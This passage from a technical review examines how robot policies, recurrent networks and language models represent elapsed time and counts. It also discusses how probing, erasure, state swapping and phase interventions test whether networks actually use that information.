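One possible remedy is to include pauses in the policy's training data, so that elapsed time no longer predicts progress so well. Zhang and An added one to three artificial pauses to 80% of the training samples. On the picking task, pauses during testing then did no further harm, but only because the model already succeeded just 24 times without them, compared with 32 for a model retrained without artificial pauses. On the swinging task, it succeeded 19 times without pauses and 10 times with them, while the comparison model succeeded 46 and 11 times. The model trained with pauses could still perform single repetitions but had largely lost the ability to count beyond one. Using fewer and shorter training pauses preserved more of this ability but left the model just as vulnerable to pauses during testing.

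Changing what the memory stores worked better. Zhang and An wrote a detector for stretches in which the robot returns to an earlier configuration without making or breaking contact with an object, while the scene around it stays the same. The memory keeps one frame from each such stretch and renumbers the remaining frames. Without retraining, successes with pauses rose from 17 to 34 at picking and from 10 to 30 at swinging. With grasps at empty air, they rose from 13 to 43. A simpler filter that dropped only still frames helped with pauses but not with wrist movements.

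The detector can also discard real work, because the scene may look the same when the robot returns to pick up the cube again after placing it. When Zhang and An ran a version of the detector on the picking demonstrations, 116 of the 191 loops it removed crossed from one sub-goal to the next. In new episodes without interruptions, the detector lowered the original policy's successes from 139 to 120 out of 150. It recovered little when the robot made many short stops at random times. It also depends on simulator signals that a real robot would have to estimate.

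Some tasks require a measure of elapsed time. In one such task, a robot has to move an object while a timer light is in a target window, and a policy with time stamps succeeded in all 50 episodes. When the stamps ran at 1.5 times the correct speed, the robot always moved too early, and at half speed it always moved too late. Hiding a pause from its memory also made it late every time, because the pause was part of the time it had to measure.

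### Measured time in a robot's recurrent memory

Zhang and An's simulated robots receive observations at a regular rate. For irregular rates, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, built a policy that receives the measured time between observations. Its memory is a recurrent state of fixed size, which makes it a useful comparison with a store of frames. At each observation, the network computes a candidate state $\hat h_n$ and a set of time constants $\tau_n$, and updates the memory by

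$$h_n = e^{-\Delta_n/\tau_n} \odot h_{n-1} + (1 - e^{-\Delta_n/\tau_n}) \odot \hat h_n ,$$

where $\Delta_n$ is the number of seconds since the last observation. If the candidate and the time constants do not change, two updates of 0.1 seconds have the same effect as one of 0.2 seconds.

In one task, a cue appears briefly at a random moment, and the robot has to cross a passage 6 to 9 seconds later. A ridge probe on the memory predicted the time since the cue with an average error of 0.037 seconds in 32 held-out episodes. Predictions from the time since the start of the episode had an error of 0.833 seconds, and predictions from the current observation had an error of 1.307 seconds. The memory thus holds the time since the cue, not just the time since the episode began.

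For a second robot policy, Liang and colleagues compared probes on different memories, each combined with the episode clock. The root-mean-square error was 0.07 seconds for their memory and 0.10 seconds for a GRU. A short history of frames gave 1.54 seconds, hardly better than the 1.57 seconds of the episode clock alone.

The GRU's memory looks almost as good by this measure, but the robot performs much worse with it when observations arrive less often than in training. At the training rate of ten observations per second, the robot crossed successfully 90.0% of the time with either memory. At five per second, it still succeeded 84.7% of the time with the new memory, but only 4.7% with the GRU. The GRU had probably learned to count observations rather than seconds. Adding the measured interval as an ordinary input raised its success rate only to 5.3%. That input was always 0.1 seconds during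 training, so the GRU was never trained to respond to other values. A probe can distinguish a clock from a count of updates only if the intervals in its data vary.

### Other stores and language models

Neither Liang and colleagues nor Zhang and An fitted probes for elapsed time to two older kinds of memory, differentiable neural computers and recurrent-memory transformers. The following predictions about where these memories might encode elapsed time are based on their designs, not on experiments. A differentiable neural computer writes to a matrix of slots and tracks how much of each slot is in use. As long as it frees no slots, total usage should rise with the number of writes. A recurrent-memory transformer reads a long sequence in segments and passes a few vectors from one segment to the next. Those vectors could carry a count of segments, while the transformer's position encoding would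 give the position within the current segment.

Language-model agents often keep their history as text, which they reread at every turn. The turn number may then be readable from the text, and it can confound probes for other quantities. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) probes language models for signals that a request lacks necessary information, in conversations of three to five turns. Relative position alone (the current turn divided by the total number of turns) predicts the probe's labels with a score of 0.934, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe for missing information could therefore succeed largely by decoding how far the conversation has progressed. The 0.934 does not come from a probe for the number of turns.

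*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) comes closer to a count, although the count is of items in a prompt rather than turns or seconds. A linear probe recovers the running count from the last token's state at every depth tested, but moving that state along the probe's direction almost never changed the model's answer. The states stored at earlier tokens act as a memory that later tokens read by attention. Replacing those at the last eight to twelve items with states from another sequence often changed the answer, and the new count was exactly the intended one in 10 of 13 cases for one model, 9 of 20 for another and 7 of 18 for a third. The count that affects the answer therefore seems to lie in this memory rather than in the final state, where the probe also finds it.

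*ChronoState* supplies the elapsed time to its language model, so the model does not have to infer it from any history. For example, the prompt might describe a saved result that stays valid for an hour, and the model has to choose between reusing and refreshing it. The system converts the elapsed seconds, $\tau$, into 31 numbers, namely $\log(1+\tau)$ and the sines and cosines of $\tau$ at 15 different rates. Trained layers use these numbers to adjust the model's activations.

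The model chose the right action in 93% of cases when given the correct time, 55% when the time input was set to zero, and 33% when it received the time from another example. In that last test, when the wrong time called for a different available action, the model chose that action in 88% to 92% of cases. The model clearly uses the time it receives, but *ChronoState* does not claim that the model keeps time by itself. A version trained with the elapsed time written in the prompt chose the right action in 99% of cases.

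*ChronoState* reports no probe of the activations in these experiments. A probe would probably succeed, because the trained layers add a weighted sum of the 31 numbers to the activations, and one of those numbers is the logarithm of the time. In the robot model without time stamps, the probe could recover time only from the stored frames and their order.

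## Whether the network uses the time a probe reads

When a network receives the time as an input, researchers can change that input and see whether the outputs change, as they did when they rescaled the time stamps in a robot's memory. A recurrent network that keeps time by itself has no such input, so researchers have to change its state instead.

The argument from a good probe score to the claim that a network uses elapsed time has four premises:

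1. A readout of the state recovers the time.
2. The network writes the time along the direction that the readout uses. Its own updates move the state that way as steps pass, and they carry the value forward.
3. Later computation, in the next update or the output layers, reads that direction.
4. Behaviour depends on it. With a different time there, the network would produce different outputs.

A probe's score on held-out episodes supports only the first premise, and the others can be false even when the probe reads the time perfectly. The second is false for the agent that kept time by moving its gaze, because its hidden layer inferred the time anew from each image. In another network, a unit might count steps exactly but have outgoing weights of zero, so the rest of the network doesn't use the count. Or the output layer might read the count but add the same amount to every action's score,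 which leaves the choice of action unchanged.

A researcher can test the second premise by changing the count and letting the network keep running. Suppose the researcher adds the equivalent of 5 steps at step 20. If the state holds a running total, the probe should read 35 at step 30. If the state instead loses half of the added amount at each step, only about 0.005 of a step would remain by then.

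The direction of the change matters too. Suppose two units hold $t+n$ and $n$, where $n$ is noise, and the probe's weights are 1 and −1. The smallest change that raises the probe's reading by 1 adds 0.5 to the first unit and subtracts 0.5 from the second, which also lowers $n$ by 0.5. The passage of one time step would instead add 1 to the first unit and leave the second unchanged. To imitate the passage of time, researchers should therefore shift the state along the average difference between real states at two times, not along the probe's weights.

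Editing the network's state along a probe's direction shows that the network uses elapsed time only if the outputs change in the way a different time would predict. In the hand-built network that counts four kinds of letters, for example, the sum of the counters gives the step count. Adding four steps along that direction raises each letter's counter by one, so the network may respond as if it had already read an "a". Its answer can therefore change even though no part of it uses the number of steps.

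Researchers can also change what the network is trained to predict. Newman and colleagues trained networks on strings of brackets, and their results suggest that training to predict the end of a string strengthens the position code. But they judge from their plots that position is linearly decodable even in the networks that weren't trained to predict the end. Position may still have helped those networks slightly, since closing brackets are more common near the maximum training length.

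On a second task, turning commands into lists of actions, the network's state instead stopped changing once the end marker became the most probable output. Newman and colleagues trained networks on lists of up to 22 actions, then tested them on longer lists, forcing each output to be the correct length. Networks trained with the marker got 18% of the longer lists right, compared with 61% for those trained without it. In translation, the marker made no consistent difference. Training with the marker changes many things at once, so these comparisons cannot show that a readable position caused the errors.

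### Erasing the time

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, distinguishes two causal tests for probes. In erasure, researchers remove the information the probe reads and measure the effect on the network's outputs. In patching, they copy activity from another run and test whether the information in it is enough to produce the behaviour.

Removing units is the simplest form of erasure, but it can miss a redundant code, in which the remaining units still hold the time. Erasing a direction is more effective in this case. For a probe with weights $w$ on rescaled states, the projection is

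$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

After the probe's direction is projected out, the probe predicts the mean step for every state. If the network keeps a running count along that direction, the projection resets the count instead of deleting it. A single projection at step 20 of a 100-step episode would set the count to about 50, and later updates would continue from there. Researchers have to repeat the projection at every step to stop the count from advancing.

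Removing a single direction may also be too little. Consider 100 time cells, each active on one step. The probe gives cell $i$ the weight $i - 50.5$, and after this direction is projected out, a linear regression of elapsed time on the cells has an R² of 0. But the current step's cell stays at 0.97 or above and no other cell exceeds 0.03, so a linear classifier can still identify every step. A network that reads the cells individually would behave almost as before, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it doesn't use time.

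Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased information more thoroughly. They fitted a linear classifier, projected out the directions it used, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this until the classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common class. They erased each grammatical property in this way from the last layer of BERT, a transformer language model with 768 units per layer, and measured how well the model could still predict words. Its accuracy before erasure was 94%.

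| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Same number of random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet erasing this information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure. Six properties are too few to establish a general relationship, but the phrase-start result alone shows that a network does not necessarily use information that a probe can read.

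The random directions matter most in the last row. Removing 738 of them causes a fall of 82 points, so the fall of 87 points is not strong evidence that BERT relies on grammatical relations. For elapsed time, removing one random direction would often be too weak a control. In a state of 128 units, it removes less than 1% of the variance on average, whereas time can be the largest component of the state. A fairer control would remove a direction with about as much variance as the time direction.

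Erasing one property can also remove others that correlate with it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by appending the correct labels to the erased states and retraining the output layer. With part-of-speech labels, word accuracy rose to 97.3%, about the same as when BERT received the labels without erasure. With grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, so the erasure had removed more than that property. The equivalent test for time is to give an agent the step number after erasing its recurrent state, as in the XLand-MiniGrid experiments. If performance recovers, that doesn't show that the original network used the information, because retraining lets a network learn a new use for it.

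The network may also rebuild what researchers erase. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. A recurrent network could likewise restore the time at the next step from units that the erasure missed. The effect of erasure also depends on the layer. Erasing phrase boundaries harmed BERT's predictions of hidden words most in the middle layers. Earlier layers may use information that the last layer does not need.

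### Effects of unfamiliar states

An intervention can miss a real cause because of redundancy, but it can also lower performance merely by putting the network in a state that never occurred in training. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025) found an example in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, a task in which the current observation contains nearly everything the agent needs, and then rebuilt each agent's hidden state at every step from only the most recent observations. Performance still fell when they kept only the current observation. They suggest that agents trained with full histories had adapted to having an earlier observation, so removing it suddenly was disruptive.

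Their main measure, which avoids such edits, uses the derivatives of an agent's outputs with respect to its past observations to calculate how far back the agent looks on average. It would not detect a pure clock, because a count that rises by the same amount whatever the agent observes has a derivative of zero with respect to every observation. Rebuilding the state from the last $m$ observations would limit such a clock's reading to at most $m$, but it would also remove everything the agent remembered from earlier. Neither test can show that a loss of performance is due to time alone.

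### Swapping counts between sequences

Researchers can replace a count with one from another run, rather than delete it, and check whether the network then behaves as the new count predicts. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained GRUs and LSTMs to read between 1 and 20 tokens, followed by a trigger, and then to write the same number of tokens and an end marker. A network could count up while reading and down while writing, which they call the up-down program. It could also use what they call the up-up program, keeping separate counts of tokens read and written and stopping when they match.

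Grant and colleagues looked for the count by learning a rotation of the state, $z = Qh$. They replaced some coordinates of $z$ with those from another sequence, rotated back and let the network continue. They trained $Q$ so that the network's outputs would match those of the program after the same swap. A test swap succeeded only if every later token was correct, including the end marker.

The table gives the success rates for 128-unit networks. In the up-up columns, the swap concerns the number of tokens read. In the "same token" version of the task, the network reads and writes the same symbol.

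| Network and task | Up-down, rotation | Up-up, rotation | Up-down, any linear map | Up-up, any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, different tokens | 99% | 54% | 99% | 98% |
| LSTM, same token | 96% | 86% | 99% | 98% |
| GRU, different tokens | 95% | 48% | 99% | 92% |
| GRU, same token | 37% | 25% | 99% | 97% |

With a rotation, the results in three of the four cases favour a single count that goes up and down. The exception is the GRU that reads and writes the same token. In a plot of its two largest components, the state moves along a line during reading. It then jumps back to the start of a parallel line and moves in the same direction during writing, at a speed that depends on the count. This resembles a code for the fraction of the interval that has passed.

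When Grant and colleagues allowed any invertible linear map instead of a rotation, almost every swap succeeded for both programs. The up-down count is the difference between the two up-up counts, so a flexible map can construct one from the other. A successful swap therefore shows that a quantity is recoverable from the state and can control the output, but not that the network keeps it as a separate variable. The maps fit a third program, which tracks the fraction completed, less well, reaching only 72% on one GRU task and 89% on the other.

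Grant and colleagues also tested individual units in an LSTM with 20 units. Two of the units followed the count closely, but swapping both transferred the count in only 39.9% of cases, and the errors had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. Swapping a single coordinate from a fitted linear map transferred it in 82.6% of cases in the same network. The two units may still contribute to the count. Swapping them leaves the old count in the other 18, so the resulting state mixes two counts.

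The swaps worked less well for large counts and for counts that were far apart, possibly because both the networks and the maps were trained more on small counts. The swaps succeeded more often as task accuracy rose during training, which suggests that the networks formed the count as they learned the task. Each token in these sequences takes one step, so the recurrent networks could be counting either tokens or steps. Grant and colleagues used filler tokens to separate the two, but only for transformers.

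### Making a network stop one copy early

In Dräger's halting study, the network reads eight symbols, each one of 16 kinds, and then an instruction to write the sequence two, three or four times. It then receives only zeros and has to keep count while it writes all the copies and an end marker, so its current state alone determines when it will stop. Dräger trained five tanh networks with 128 units and five linear state space models of the same size. All ten stopped at the correct step on every held-out sequence in the main tests.

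With $n$ copies left, $p$ symbols of the current copy already written, and eight symbols per copy, the number of steps remaining is

$$\tau = 8n - p .$$

In the tanh networks, the average distance between states with the same sequence and the same $\tau$ but different instructions was 0.165 times the distance between states one copy apart.

The largest components of the state mostly reflect which symbol the network is writing, so Dräger first subtracted each symbol's average state. A linear readout from the two largest remaining components then predicted $\tau$ on new sequences with an R² between 0.73 and 0.98 across the five networks. These two components beat all 32 random pairs of directions Dräger tried in each network. The subtraction uses the identity of the current symbol, which an ordinary linear probe does not receive.

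To examine how the networks carry the countdown forward, Dräger compared runs on the same sequence with different instructions. The difference between their states, $\Delta_t$, isolates the effect of the instruction. While the input is zero, it follows

$$\Delta_{t+1} = D_{t+1} W_h \Delta_t ,$$

where $W_h$ contains the recurrent weights and the diagonal matrix $D_{t+1}$ shrinks the difference in each unit according to how flat the tanh is there. This formula is an identity and holds for any two runs, so the informative part is what happens when $D$ changes. If Dräger moved the shrinkage factors to other units, only 1% of the reconstructed outputs were correct. With factors averaged over other sequences at the same step, 86% were correct. The countdown therefore depends heavily on which units shrink the difference and when, and much less on the stored symbols. In these calculations, the altered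 states did not go back into the network, so they show how it writes the countdown rather than how it behaves.

For the behavioural test, Dräger fitted a transformation from states with $n$ copies left to matching states with $n-1$ left:

$$T(h) = h + \bar\delta + M(h - \bar h) .$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average difference between the two kinds of state, $\bar h$ is the average starting state, and the matrix $M$ adjusts the change to the particular state. Dräger applied $T$ once, at a boundary between copies, and let the unchanged network continue:

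| Change to the state | Stops one copy early | Symbols correct | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted transformation | 99.5% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Average change only | 82.9% | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| Transformation fitted to shuffled targets | 45.6% | 4.9% | 0% |
| State replaced by the average target | 52.0% | 4.6% | 0% |

This is much stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy after a lesion, because many kinds of damage could make a network fail, but few would make it stop exactly eight steps early and still write the right symbols. The average change alone produces most of the effect, so much of the difference between one count and the next is the same for every sequence. In the last two controls, the network loses the stored sequence but still stops at the intended time in about half of cases, which suggests that an average state carries some of the timing without the content.

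The experiment shows that the network's stopping time depends on differences between states with different counts remaining. It does not show that the network reads the time from the two components that predict $\tau$, because Dräger applied the transformation to all 128 units. The arrangement of states also varied more among networks trained on one to six copies. Four of five learned the task, and only two of those four had the same arrangement and responded to the transformation at every count.

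### Stopping by phase

The state space models carry the countdown in 64 pairs of coordinates, or planes, each rotating at its own fixed speed. The instruction sets a starting phase in each plane. The output layer adds the contributions of all the planes, and the sum determines whether the model outputs the end marker or a symbol.

An idealised version shows how rotations can mark one moment. Give every plane the same size and choose the phases so that all the contributions peak at step $u^*$:

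$$s(u) = \sum_{q=1}^{64} \cos\bigl(\omega_q (u - u^*)\bigr) .$$

At $u = u^*$ the sum is 64. At other times, if the phases are unrelated, its magnitude is typically about 6. The sum therefore identifies the stopping time, which no single plane does, because each peaks repeatedly.

Dräger found a weaker version of this pattern. Contributions largely cancelled each other during copying and lined up near the end. The five models scored between 2.61 and 3.60 at the stopping step, on a scale where unrelated contributions score about 1 and 64 equal, perfectly aligned contributions score 8.

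Two interventions changed the phases of the difference between runs while keeping its size in every plane. Three others added a direction to the first output state of a three-copy run, to make the model write one, two, four or five copies instead. The ranges cover the five models:

| Change to the state | Stops at the intended step | Symbols correct |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random rotation in each plane | 1.5–4.7% | 99.9–100% |
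| Same random rotation in every plane | 26.8–31.6% | 100% |
| One fitted direction | 91.1–97.6% | 99.8–100% |
| Average effect of the instruction | 54.8–72.4% | 95.0–99.1% |
| Random direction of the same length | 0–0.1% | 95.3–97.5% |

Rotating the planes separately almost abolished correct stopping without damaging the copied symbols, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The planes' relative phases are therefore necessary for correct timing, but they are not sufficient, because rotating all the planes by the same angle preserves these phases and still prevents most correct stops. The combined signal must also point in the right direction for the output layer. Both kinds of rotation preserve the size of every contribution, so they cannot show whether those sizes matter.

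In the idealised sum, removing ten planes would lower the peak from 64 to 54, but the peak would still stand out clearly. Researchers who ran a lesion study might conclude that none of the planes matters much, even though the model depends on how they line up. For a code of this kind, they can learn more by disturbing the relations between units than by removing the units.

A single direction can control the code even when the code is distributed. Dräger fitted one direction $\xi$ per model so that adding $(r-3)\xi$ would produce $r$ copies. The fit used one, two and five copies, and the direction then produced four copies on every new sequence in every model. It also produced five copies, one more than the models were trained on, but failed at six.

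However, Dräger fitted $\xi$ to produce the desired outputs, not to predict the time, and reports no time readout for these models. The direction shows that the stopping time is easy to control from the state. The average effect of the instruction is closer to how the model itself sets the count, but it worked less often. This may be because the instructions are three separate symbols, so the change from two copies to three need not match the change from three to four.

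### One countdown or two indices

Dräger leaves open whether the tanh networks represent a single countdown, $\tau$, or two indices, one for the copies left and one for the position within the current copy. Every sequence has eight symbols, so each value of $\tau$ corresponds to exactly one pair of indices. The fitted transformation does not distinguish the two possibilities either, because removing one copy is the same change as removing eight steps.

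Other measurements fit both accounts. After subtracting each copy's average state, Dräger found that the state followed nearly the same path in successive copies, with a cosine similarity of 0.939. Shifting one path by a single position lowered the similarity to −0.138. An index that restarts with each copy would produce this pattern. The pattern is also compatible with a single countdown, because the network has to write the same symbols in the same order each time.

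Dräger proposes varying sequence length independently of the number of copies. In networks trained this way, a researcher could fit the change for "one copy fewer" on eight-symbol sequences and apply it to five-symbol ones. A network with a single countdown should stop eight steps early, and one with a separate index for copies should stop five steps early.
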